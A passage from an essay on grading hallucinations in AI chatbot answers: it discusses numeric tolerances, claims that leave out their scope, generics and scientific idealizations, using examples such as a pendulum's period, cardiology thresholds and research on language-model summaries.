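The pendulum calculation needs a much tighter tolerance. A pupil who rounds the acceleration due to gravity up to 10 metres per second squared gets 1.99 seconds, an error of 1%. A tolerance of 15% would accept anything from 1.71 to 2.31 seconds, including the period of a pendulum 28% too short or 32% too long. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tolerance may affect their results, especially on questions that require high precision.

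*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) plants patterns in tables of data and asks AI models to find them. One question asks which column has a "sweet spot" at which results are best, and at what value. The model's value must be within 5% of the reference answer. Some tolerance is unavoidable because the reference answer is itself an estimate, made by fitting two curves to the data and averaging their peaks. But the scoring rules state the 5% without giving a reason for it. A percentage would also be stricter for peaks closer to zero. If the column recorded temperature in degrees Celsius, a model could be off by only 0.1 degrees for a peak at 2 degrees, but by 1.5 degrees for a peak at 30.

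An alternative is to set an absolute tolerance for each question. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for 36 numeric biology problems in *SpatialBench*. The tolerances are meant to avoid penalizing scientifically equivalent answers, such as small deviations around a threshold that analysts choose by looking at the data. They refined each problem with experts until the intended answer held up under any reasonable choice of method, then inspected failed answers by hand to see whether the model or the grader was at fault. This takes far more work than picking a percentage, but the tolerance can then reflect how much competent analysts would differ.

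### When a small error matters

Experts do not differ in this way about a number that a committee has fixed. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined answers to 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Of the questions, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for facts. The process had three steps:

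1. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. Its instructions were to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from the guidelines. It marked the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the smaller model checked the new answer, for up to three rounds.

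Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which makes 1,920 runs. The smaller model refuted 606 claims on its first pass, including many repeats, and they audited all of these by hand:

| Result of the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the grader was wrong | 235 | 39% |
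| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the flagged claims were therefore real hallucinations. After merging repeats, a hospital doctor confirmed 59 separate hallucinations. Of these, 25 (42.4%) were wrong numeric thresholds, a category that includes doses and other cut-offs. Another 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, such as turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

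Masimov and colleagues describe most of these errors as near misses, which a percentage tolerance lets through. In a separate check, the same doctor reviewed 100 claims that the grader had accepted, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and five were wrong. Two of the five contained the same near miss, a threshold of 175 beats per minute for a type of fast heart rhythm when the guideline's threshold is 170.

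Giving the threshold as 175 instead of 170 is an error of 2.9%, so a 5% tolerance would accept it. But the threshold sorts patients into groups, and the error would put someone with a rate of 172 in the wrong one. The error can't be excused as rounding either, because 170 is the rounder number.

The 42.4% figure would probably be lower in most other subjects, because the instructions asked for thresholds and half of the questions came from the guideline with the most thresholds. One doctor made all the clinical judgments. The audit measured agreement with the guidelines, not harm to patients, and it does not show how many of the 25 wrong thresholds were close enough to pass a 5% rule.

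The table applies each rule to the pendulum and the heart rate, using 2.006 and 170 as the reference answers and taking all their digits as significant.

| Rule | Accepted periods (seconds) | "Two seconds" | Accepted heart rates | "175" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last significant figure | 2.0055 to 2.0065 | fails | 169.5 to 170.5 | fails |
| Exact match | 2.006 | fails | 170 | fails |
| Within 1% | 1.986 to 2.026 | passes | 168.3 to 171.7 | fails |
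| Within 5% | 1.906 to 2.106 | passes | 161.5 to 178.5 | passes |
| Within 15% | 1.705 to 2.307 | passes | 144.5 to 195.5 | passes |

Only the 1% rule accepts the harmless error and rejects the medical one, and this is partly luck, since it would also accept a threshold of 171. Rounding the reference to the precision of the answer would also judge both claims correctly, but it would accept an answer of "170" when the figure in a guideline is 172.

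Giving the period of a one-metre pendulum as "two seconds" is not precise enough for a clockmaker. A clockmaker who took the figure literally and made a pendulum exactly one metre long would build a clock that loses more than four minutes a day. A pendulum with a period of exactly two seconds is about 99.4 centimetres long.

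## How should a claim be judged when it leaves its scope unsaid?

A grader can compare "two seconds" with a measured value, but claims (e) and (f) contain no number. "Metal rods lengthen when they warm up" and "Pendulum clocks run slow in summer" are true of some rods and clocks and false of others, so the grader first has to decide which rods and clocks the chatbot meant.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, use "scope" for the details that fix a question's answer, such as which place or year it is about. If v(s) is the correct value for scope s, then a claim that assigns the value x to scope s is true when

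x = v(s)

If a chatbot gives x but not s, the formula is missing an input. Two graders who each fill in a different s can then reach opposite verdicts even if they agree on all the facts.

### What a claim can leave out

| Missing scope | Claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | California's minimum wage is $10 an hour | on 1 January 2016 | a year earlier, when it was $9 |
| Place or jurisdiction | Citizens can vote in national elections at 16 | in Austria | in the United States |
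| Population | Honey is safe to eat | for healthy adults | for babies under one, who can get botulism from it |
| Conditions | Metal rods lengthen when they warm up | if they are free to expand | if clamps hold both ends |
| The group that "every" covers | Every bottle is empty | of the bottles in one kitchen | of all the bottles in the world |

In 2000, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó examined sentences like "Every bottle is empty". Someone who says this after a party doesn't mean every bottle in the world. Kent Bach, another philosopher, holds that the words are still about all bottles, and that the speaker means something narrower than the words express. Stanley and Szabó think the sentence itself expresses the restriction. On their account, the noun "bottle" comes with an unspoken variable, and the context gives it a value such as "in this kitchen".

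One of their arguments is that the group can change within a single sentence. In "At every school, most pupils passed", "most pupils" covers the pupils of a different school each time, so a listener can't pick one group and apply it throughout.

A grader who follows Bach and checks only the literal words would mark almost every ordinary use of "all" and "every" as false, while one who follows Stanley and Szabó would mark most of them true. But the second grader can do this only when the context provides a narrower group. If a patient asks which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy and a chatbot answers "All of them", the answer is false on either view, because nothing in the conversation excludes tetracyclines, which can harm the baby's teeth and bones.

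### Generalizations that tolerate exceptions

Claims (e) and (f) are generics, which are general statements about a kind of thing without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Most people accept the generic "Birds fly" even though penguins don't fly, while "All birds fly" is false.

No fixed percentage of a kind's members has to fit a generic claim for the claim to be true. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" seems true, although perhaps one mosquito in a hundred carries it. "Books are paperbacks" seems false, although most books are, and any threshold low enough to make the mosquito claim true would make this one true too. People also accept "Ducks lay eggs" and reject "Ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs, since only females lay them.

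The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in 2008 that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalizing, which would explain why young children master them so easily. On Leslie's account, the number of examples a generic needs depends on the property:

- If the property is of a sort that characterizes the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, some examples are enough, as long as the other members merely lack the property. Male ducks don't lay eggs, but they don't bear live young either. "Ducks are female" fails because the other ducks have a rival property, being male.
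- If the property is striking or dangerous, a few examples are enough, as long as the other members are disposed to have it too. Any mosquito could carry the virus.
- Otherwise, almost all members must have the property.

A rival account treats people as intuitive statisticians. They weigh how common a property is within the kind (prevalence, P) against how well it distinguishes the kind from others (cue validity, C). Ryu and colleagues fitted a formula to human ratings in 2022, and Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduced it from the published data:

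A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3. P runs from 0 to 100, and C from −3 to +3. The values of P and C below are guesses meant to show how the formula works.

| Generic | P | C | Predicted A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus | 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Ducks are female | 50 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| (e) Metal rods lengthen when they warm up | 98 | 0 | 2.1 |
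| (f) Pendulum clocks run slow in summer | 40 | 2 | 1.3 |

Claim (e) is true on both accounts, because nearly all metal rods lengthen. The accounts probably differ on (f). Running slow in summer is neither the purpose of a clock nor particularly striking, so on Leslie's account (f) is true only if almost all pendulum clocks do it, and many don't. On the statistical account (f) is true, because the problem is much more common in pendulum clocks than in other clocks.

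Linguists often analyse generics in another way, which *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts. They assume an unspoken operator, Gen, that works a little like "generally" and divides the sentence into the cases it covers and what it attributes to them:

Gen [x is a pendulum clock, and it is summer] [x runs slow]

A defender of (f) could add "x has an ordinary metal rod and stands in a room that warms up" to the first bracket, much as Stanley and Szabó add "in this kitchen". A grader can see from the analysis where the missing condition belongs, but can't tell from the sentence whether to add it.

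Abassy and colleagues also asked 12 language models to rate generics. Whether a model judged a statement accurate usually had the most influence on whether it accepted the statement, but models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had judged accurate. Prompting a grader to judge whether a generic is acceptable, rather than whether it is accurate, could therefore produce a higher hallucination rate.

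The models identified which properties were striking but, unlike people on Leslie's account, did not accept generics on that basis. People may not do so consistently either. Hermans and colleagues found in 2026 that danger affected people's judgments only when the property was neither very rare nor very common.

### Questions that leave out their scope

Sometimes the question is at fault because it leaves its scope unsaid. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. The reference answer is Manchester City. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong, although Leicester has played in the Championship, England's second division.

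Huang and colleagues used a small language model to look for underspecified questions among 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. A question is underspecified if it has no single interpretation without further context. The model flagged 15.9% of the quiz questions from TriviaQA and 53.4% of the questions from FRAMES, which often require several steps.

They then had either GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions and had the other model answer them. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

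| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |

The gains are large, but the model that rewrote the questions had access to the reference answers, so it could add hints along with the missing scope. Huang and colleagues call the results an upper bound for this reason.

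The percentages of underspecified questions are also rough. The classifier was right about 77% of the questions in a small expert-checked set and 71% in a larger set. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, it would report 23% for a benchmark with no underspecified questions, which is more than it reported for TriviaQA. Some of the flagged questions also have a problem other than underspecification. One is about the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father, and the classifier flagged it because the cause of death is disputed.

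### When a chatbot drops the scope

Chatbots can also leave out limits that their sources state. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it was a generic statement, described the results in the present tense or recommended an action.

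In one of the studies, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Text generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses and the 26 weeks.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. These figures are the percentage of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the percentage of original texts with them. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained generalized conclusions, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries under the simplest prompt, a difference of 26 percentage points. Counting only the summaries that broadened their own source gives a similar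 range, 29% to 73%.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models are now old, so the rates may be different today.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarized the same 100 medical articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the difference in how often they generalized was smaller than that ratio. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, for example, 76% of the models' summaries would have, or about twice as many.

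These results concern reference faithfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were true. Some of the changes they counted are also slight. One original said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of a certain type, and they counted its summary as overgeneralized because it put this in the present tense.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, separate widened scope from raised certainty. They had 14 models answer 222 questions using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and support each claim with an exact quote. Another model then judged whether the quote supported the claim. If not, it could give one of these reasons, among others:

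- scope inflation, if the quote states a narrower group and the claim widens it, such as from patients with diabetes to all patients
- strength inflation, if the claim makes the quote's statement stronger or more certain, such as by changing "may consider" to "should".

Zhang and colleagues repeated the judging with two other models. Adding up the counts for all 14 models gives these rates, as shares of the 7,049 claims with an exact quote:

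| Judge | Widened scope | Raised certainty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.0% | 3.1% |

All three judges found raised certainty more often than widened scope, but their rates for widened scope differ by more than a factor of two. Two people checked 70 of DeepSeek's verdicts and largely agreed with them (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). They checked only how far the quote supported the claim, not why it fell short.

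The rates for widened scope probably leave out many cases, because the judge can give this reason only if the quote mentions the narrower group, and Zhang and colleagues asked for short quotes. If the guideline names the group only in the sentence before the quote, the judge can't tell that the claim is too broad.

### Four choices for the grader

One option is to judge the claim by the scope its words most naturally suggest, as guests do when they take "every bottle is empty" to mean every bottle at the party. But what seems natural depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 people with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with higher degrees. They rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

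Biomedical researchers rated generics such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" about 0.5 points lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them about 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 0.5 points higher. A machine grader may therefore interpret a medical claim more broadly than the scientist who wrote it or the patient who reads it.

Even experts in the same field can read a claim differently. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five medical experts to check claims from Reddit against abstracts of clinical trials. One claim was that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems, which could mean relief within days or slow improvement. Another was that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods.

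In the final round, all five experts checked the same five claims, and the kappa for their verdicts was only 0.12. This figure overstates their disagreement. The experts unanimously chose "No Relevant Abstracts" for three of the claims, and that label made up 20 of the 25 verdicts. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when one label is this common. Five claims are also too few for a reliable estimate.

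The group discussions are better evidence that unclear claims caused disagreement. They also showed that experts disagreed about how serious an error was. Even if everyone took the claim about pineapple juice to mean relief within days, one expert might see a small inaccuracy and another a harmful falsehood. Experts often accepted each other's explanations even though they chose different labels.

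A grader can avoid some of this guesswork by taking the scope from the user's question. Zhang and colleagues tell their judge not to penalize a claim for omitting a condition that the question already contains. If a nurse asks about a patient with diabetes, the answer need not repeat "in patients with diabetes" in every sentence.

This works only if the question is clear, and Huang and colleagues found that many are not. The grader must also notice when evidence has a different scope from the question. Wang and colleagues tested six fairly small models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly unaided. When shown a true statement about the wrong time, place or entity, such as the minimum wage in a different year, the models switched to the corresponding wrong answer 29.3% of the time. When asked directly about a sample of these statements, they recognized only 62.4%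 as out of scope. Adding a statement with the right scope almost eliminated the switches, so a grader should search for evidence that exactly matches the question's scope.

The question may also rest on a mistake. The person who asked about herbs wanted their ADHD medication to work throughout the month and believed their menstrual cycle was interfering with it. The experts thought this belief was wrong. Joseph and colleagues warn that if a grader picks a meaning for "regulating the cycle" and marks the claim true, the verdict could seem to support the belief without helping the person.

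A stricter grader could demand that the answer state its scope. Many people would support this for research findings. Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report a treatment's success in a study, and 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6% chose the generic version, "XYZ is an effective treatment", whereas ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time.

However, a grader that required every claim to state its full scope would have no clear place to stop. The claim about metal rods would need to mention clamps, special alloys and the temperature range, and a critic could still find another exception. A chatbot trained to satisfy this grader would fill its explanations with conditions that few readers need.

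Finally, the grader could mark the claim uncheckable. Joseph and colleagues recommend that a fact-checking system ask users what they mean, and abstain if it still can't find relevant evidence. That works in a conversation, but someone grading a finished answer can't ask. Leaving such claims out of the hallucination rate would also reward vagueness, as happens when a decomposer refuses ambiguous sentences. The label is also unnecessary when the verdict is the same under every reasonable scope. "Pendulum clocks run fast in summer because their metal rods expand" is false whichever clocks and summers it refers to, because a longer pendulum swings more slowly.

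### Rods, clocks and drugs

The missing conditions in (e) are harmless in an answer to a school pupil. Almost any metal rod the pupil comes across will lengthen when it warms, and the exceptions don't affect the explanation of how a clock keeps time. The same sentence would mislead an apprentice clockmaker who asked which metals to use for a pendulum, because the apprentice needs to know about the alloys that barely expand.

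Claim (f) is riskier because the exceptions are common. If it appears in an explanation of why heat affects a pendulum, the pupil can probably work out that it applies only when the clock gets warm. But suppose the pupil's grandmother asks whether to adjust her clock for the summer, and the chatbot answers with (f). If her clock compensates for temperature, she may speed it up and make it run fast. The answer misled her by leaving out the condition that decides what she should do. She can at least compare the clock with her phone after a week and undo the change.

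"Low-dose aspirin prevents heart attacks" has much the same form as (f), but the omitted population matters more. Doctors commonly prescribe aspirin to people who have already had a heart attack. For a healthy 75-year-old, the risk of serious bleeding generally outweighs the benefit. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether it applies to them, and those who wrongly take aspirin may not discover the mistake until they start bleeding. Laypeople also tend to read medical generics more broadly than biomedical researchers do, so it isn't safe to assume they will supply the missing limits.

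Generics can also make a rare danger sound common. If "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true on Leslie's account, then "Statins cause severe muscle damage" may be true for the same reason, although very few patients suffer it. A patient who thinks the damage is common might stop taking a drug they need. Even if the claim is an acceptable generic, it can be a bad answer to "Should I keep taking my statins?", because it omits how often the damage occurs, which the patient needs to know.

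## Is an idealized textbook statement an error?

Claims (e) and (f) are exactly true of some rods and clocks, but claim (c), that a pendulum's period depends only on its length, is not exactly true of any real pendulum. Physics teachers make claim (c) even though they know it isn't exactly true.

Philosophers of science disagree about whether such statements are true, false or something else. The size of the error in (c) is easier to settle.

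### How wrong is the pendulum claim?

When a pendulum hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a strength proportional to sin θ. Textbooks replace sin θ by θ itself, measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), because this makes the equation easy to solve. For a pendulum of length L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the period is then

T = 2π√(L/g)

Neither the width of the swing nor the weight of the bob appears in this formula. But sin θ is always slightly smaller than θ, so the real pull is weaker than in the simplified equation, and the swing takes longer. If θ now stands for the widest angle on each side, a better formula is

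T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

A swing of 20 degrees (0.349 radians) to each side lengthens the period by 0.349² ÷ 16, or about 0.76%. The table shows how this and other changes affect a clock that would otherwise keep perfect time.

| Change | Effect on the period | Clock loses, per day |
|---|---|---|
| From tiny swings to 3 degrees each side | +0.017% | 15 seconds |
| From tiny swings to 20 degrees each side | +0.76% | 11 minutes |
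| From the North Pole to the equator | +0.26% | almost 4 minutes |

The last row is about gravity, not the width of the swing. Gravity is about 0.5% weaker at the equator than at the poles, and a pendulum's period depends on the square root of gravity. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a clock adjusted in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Even an ideal pendulum would take nearly two and a half times as long to swing on the Moon, so (c) also has an unstated scope.

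These effects are small compared with that of length, since doubling the length makes the period 41% longer. They are also too small to matter in a typical school experiment. Ten swings of a one-metre pendulum take 20.06 seconds if they are tiny and 20.21 seconds if they reach 20 degrees on each side, and a pupil's stopwatch timing could easily be off by more than that. Pupils do notice that a heavier bob doesn't change the period, which is probably the main thing a teacher wants (c) to convey.

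A clockmaker can correct a constant error by shortening the pendulum a little, but the error changes when the width of the swing does. If the swing narrows from 3 degrees to 2.5 as the oil in the clock thickens, the clock gains about 4.5 seconds a day. If it narrows from 20 degrees to 18, the clock gains about two minutes a day. Huygens fitted curved guides beside the pendulum's cord to correct for this, but a clockmaker who took (c) literally would think the guides unnecessary.

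### Laws that nothing obeys exactly

Some philosophers think that much of physics is in the same position as (c). Cartwright (1983), in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, argues that the fundamental laws are false if one reads them as descriptions of real things. The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m and m′ at a distance r as

F = Gmm′/r²

where G is a constant. But many bodies also carry an electric charge, and the force between them is then different. In a hydrogen atom the electric attraction is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational one, so the formula is not even roughly right about the total force.

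One reply is that the law has an unspoken condition, "if no other forces are at work". Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* clause, Latin for "other things being equal". Cartwright accepts that the law may be true with this clause, but thinks it is then not very useful. It covers only cases where gravity acts alone, and physicists mostly want to explain cases where several forces act together.

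Another reply is that the law describes only the part of the force that comes from gravity. Cartwright answers that only the combined force exists, and that adding up the parts is only a step in people's calculations. This view is hard to accept as a grading rule, because physics courses routinely treat the parts as real, and a grader who didn't would have to mark the law of gravitation as a hallucination.

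Textbooks often leave the conditions out at first. In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, another essay from the same book, Cartwright describes how an optics textbook presents Snell's law, which says how far light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another. The law appears on page 21 without qualification. Readers learn some 500 pages later that it holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. Other materials generally produce two bent rays instead of one. Adding "for the most part" would not make the law true, because Cartwright says that most materials have optical properties that vary with direction.

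On a strict reading, then, the textbook contains a false statement on page 21. Cartwright thinks there are good reasons to keep the simple version. It tells scientists what sort of explanation to look for, and they can use it for materials that nearly meet the condition, in which the two rays are very close together.

A more serious objection to *ceteris paribus* clauses is that they make a law empty. If "other things being equal" just means "unless something interferes", nothing could count against the law, because its defenders could blame any exception on interference. The same defense would protect an obviously false law, such as "All pendulums take a minute to swing, other things being equal".

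Listing the conditions without mentioning the result answers this charge. This is easy for (c): the swings are tiny, there is no friction, the rod doesn't stretch and the pendulum stays in one place. A physicist can check how closely a pendulum meets each condition without timing it.

Outside physics the list may be impossible to complete. Cartwright planted camellias in composted manure because they do well in rich soil, but the manure was still warm and many of them died. The heat was the right explanation, but Cartwright knew of no law for which camellias die in soil that is both rich and hot. A grader could fill in the clause for (c) from a physics book, but not for "Camellias do well in rich soil".

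### Falsehoods that help people understand

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. His three kinds differ in what the distortion is for:

- Galilean idealization makes a problem simple enough to solve, and scientists expect to put the complications back later.
- Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most.
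- Multiple-models idealization uses several incompatible models, each of which is good for something different.

Claim (c) belongs to both of the first two kinds. Physicists replaced sin θ by θ to solve an equation, and teachers keep the result because it isolates the role of length. Intention is little help to a grader, because the sentence is the same whether or not the chatbot that wrote it understands the simplification.

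Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls some idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". They are false, but "true enough" for their purpose, which is to help people understand. In a 2017 book with the same title, Elgin adds that they are central to what science offers, not just teaching aids. Scientists expect better models, not "the unvarnished truth", to replace the current ones.

One of Elgin's examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, and that their shares in a population are p and q. If the population is infinite and mates at random, and there is no mutation, migration or natural selection, the next generation will contain

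p² with two copies of the first version, 2pq with one of each, and q² with two copies of the second.

If the shares are 60% and 40%, for example, 48% of the next generation will have one copy of each version. Elgin insists that the model is not an approximation, since no population is "nearly infinite". Biologists use it to work out what would happen without evolution, and so how much difference evolution makes. If only 30% of a population has one copy of each, they know that at least one of the model's assumptions is badly wrong.

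On Elgin's view, scientists can accept such a model, meaning they use it as a basis for reasoning, without believing it. This gives a grader a reason to call (c) acceptable but not to call it true. A benchmark with only two labels would still have to count it as false.

Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, goes further and argues that idealizations help because they are false. (Veritism is the view that explanations have to be true.) The world is complicated, and a fully accurate account can hide the pattern that someone wants to understand. This would explain why scientists still use the simple law for ideal gases when they have more accurate equations, and why they may have several accounts of the same thing, each simplified differently. If Potochnik is right, a chatbot that added the correction for wide swings could make its answer more accurate but worse for a pupil.

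Potochnik also separates an idealization from the result it makes possible. The assumption that a gas consists of point-like particles that exert no forces on each other is an idealization, and need not be close to true. The gas law that follows from it should be approximately true. This distinction matters when a benchmark splits an answer into claims. "Ignoring friction, the period depends only on length" might yield the claim "A pendulum has no friction", which is false. A grader should treat that claim as an assumption and check only the result.

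Other philosophers, including Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) in *Idealizations and Understanding*, defend the importance of truth. As Potochnik describes their position, the falsehoods are useful in practice but add nothing to knowledge. But neither camp claims that real gases consist of points, and Potochnik says that both recognize the value of idealizations and require some degree of accuracy.

### True in the model

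There is also a way to say that (c) is simply true. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, set out three statements that can't all be correct:

1. Scientific claims have to be true to be acceptable.
2. People have to take scientific claims literally.
3. Much of what science produces is literally false but still acceptable.

Elgin gives up the first statement, while Frigg and Nguyen would rather give up the second. They compare a model to a map. Chicago and London may be 40 centimetres apart on a world map, but anyone who knows the scale, 1 millimetre to 10 miles, can work out that the real distance is 4,000 miles. Models also need a key that translates facts about the model into facts about the world. Someone using a model of a frictionless pendulum should infer that friction has a negligible effect on ordinary timekeeping, not that the pendulum in a grandfather clock has no friction.

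Under a similar key, (c) means that the width of the swing makes a negligible difference to the period. This is a claim about real clocks, and it can be false. It is reasonable for a household clock that swings 3 degrees to each side and so loses 15 seconds a day, but wrong for one that swings 20 degrees and loses 11 minutes.

A cruder version of this reply puts "in this model" in front of the sentence. "In the simple model, a pendulum's period at a given place depends only on its length" is true because it follows from the formula. But the same prefix also makes claims from discredited theories true. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. "In the caloric theory, heat is a fluid" is true, but a chatbot that tells a pupil "Heat is a fluid" has still made a mistake. A grader can use the model to work out what a sentence means, but then has to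 check whether the sentence fits the real system closely enough, as Norton's demotion of an idealization to an approximation also requires.

The key is often missing as well. Car makers print a warning on wing mirrors that objects are closer than they appear, but models rarely come with such a warning. Frigg and Nguyen say that students learn to interpret models on the job. Someone with a physics degree will read (c) as a statement about small swings, but a pupil who has never come across the simple model can't be expected to.

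### What removing an idealization can justify

The traditional way to tell whether an idealized model is close enough to reality is to put the missing details back and see how much changes. Critics object that this would require a complete description of the world, which nobody has. Luo and Chua (2026) reply in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that it is enough to compare the model with something more realistic, even if that is idealized too.

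Luo and Chua use the pendulum's small-angle simplification as an example. The equation sin θ = θ is false for every angle except zero, and whether the error matters depends on the purpose. They point out that this doesn't make the answer arbitrary, because the size of the error and the precision of the instruments that might detect it are both facts. At 3 degrees θ is 0.05% larger than sin θ, and at 20 degrees it is 2% larger.

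The most rigorous comparison uses a mathematical limit. If f is the simple formula and g* the more realistic one, the simple formula passes if

f ÷ g* → 1

as some quantity approaches its idealized value. For the pendulum, the ratio of the two periods is 1 ÷ (1 + θ²/16). It is 0.992 at 20 degrees and 0.9998 at 3 degrees, and approaches 1 as the swing shrinks to nothing.

The gas law works in the same way. For n moles of an ideal gas with pressure P, volume V and temperature T, the law is PV = nRT, where R is a constant. The van der Waals equation adds a number a for the attraction between particles and a number b for the space they take up:

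(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

When a and b are zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. Comparing the two shows that the ideal gas law works well at low pressure and high temperature. The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, since it still treats the particles as hard spheres.

Luo and Chua also quote the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Claim (c) partly fails this test because the word "only" depends on the idealization. When wide swings are allowed, a longer pendulum still takes longer, but the width also makes a difference.

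The limit test does not always work. In some models, the assumptions are so interdependent that no one can adjust them separately. In others, the results change abruptly at the limit. For example, a curved universe should turn smoothly into a flat one as the cosmological constant (which describes the energy of empty space) shrinks to zero, but the calculated energy jumps.

Physicists may then compare a model with measurements instead. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom won support largely because it predicted a value very close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The model has electrons moving along definite orbits, a picture physicists have since abandoned. So a good match with measurements may justify a model's prediction without justifying its explanation, and a chatbot's answer may contain both.

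### Scoring partial truth

If (c) is false but close to the truth, a benchmark could give it part of a point. Karl Popper and later philosophers tried to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Their accounts typically compare a theory with a complete true description of its subject, which is more than a benchmark has. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, has the more modest aim of scoring individual claims against the available evidence. The score of a numerical claim is

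score = 1 − (size of the error ÷ scale)

or zero if the error is larger than the scale. The person doing the assessment chooses the scale to suit the purpose, and it is often the measured value itself.

Claim (c) contains no number, but it implies that a one-metre pendulum has the same period, 2.006 seconds, whether its swings are wide or tiny. At an amplitude of 20 degrees, the period is actually 2.021 seconds. The table scores this prediction on two scales, the period itself and an error large enough to put a clock out by one minute a day.

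| Swing to each side | Score, scale = the period | Score, scale = one minute a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| 20 degrees | 0.992 | 0 |

The same claim about a pendulum can score 0.992 or 0, depending on the scale. Romero acknowledges this and says that the scale needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. The formula therefore doesn't determine how much error to allow. But benchmark designers who use it have to state how much they allow, which they wouldn't have to do if they only prompted for "accurate" answers.

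For a description with several claims, Romero averages the claims' scores, weighting each by its relevance to the question. In one example, a laboratory report gives an electrical resistance as 10 ohms when the measured value is 100, so the claim scores 0.1. Adding nine accurate but irrelevant measurements of the equipment would raise a plain average to 0.91. Giving the irrelevant claims zero weight keeps the score at 0.1.

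If every claim is either fully true or fully false and all have equal weight, the average is the share of true claims. Romero notes that the philosophers Gustavo Cevolani and Gerhard Schurz used this share as a basic measure of approximate truth. FACTSCORE reports essentially the same share for a biography, using support from Wikipedia as a proxy for truth.

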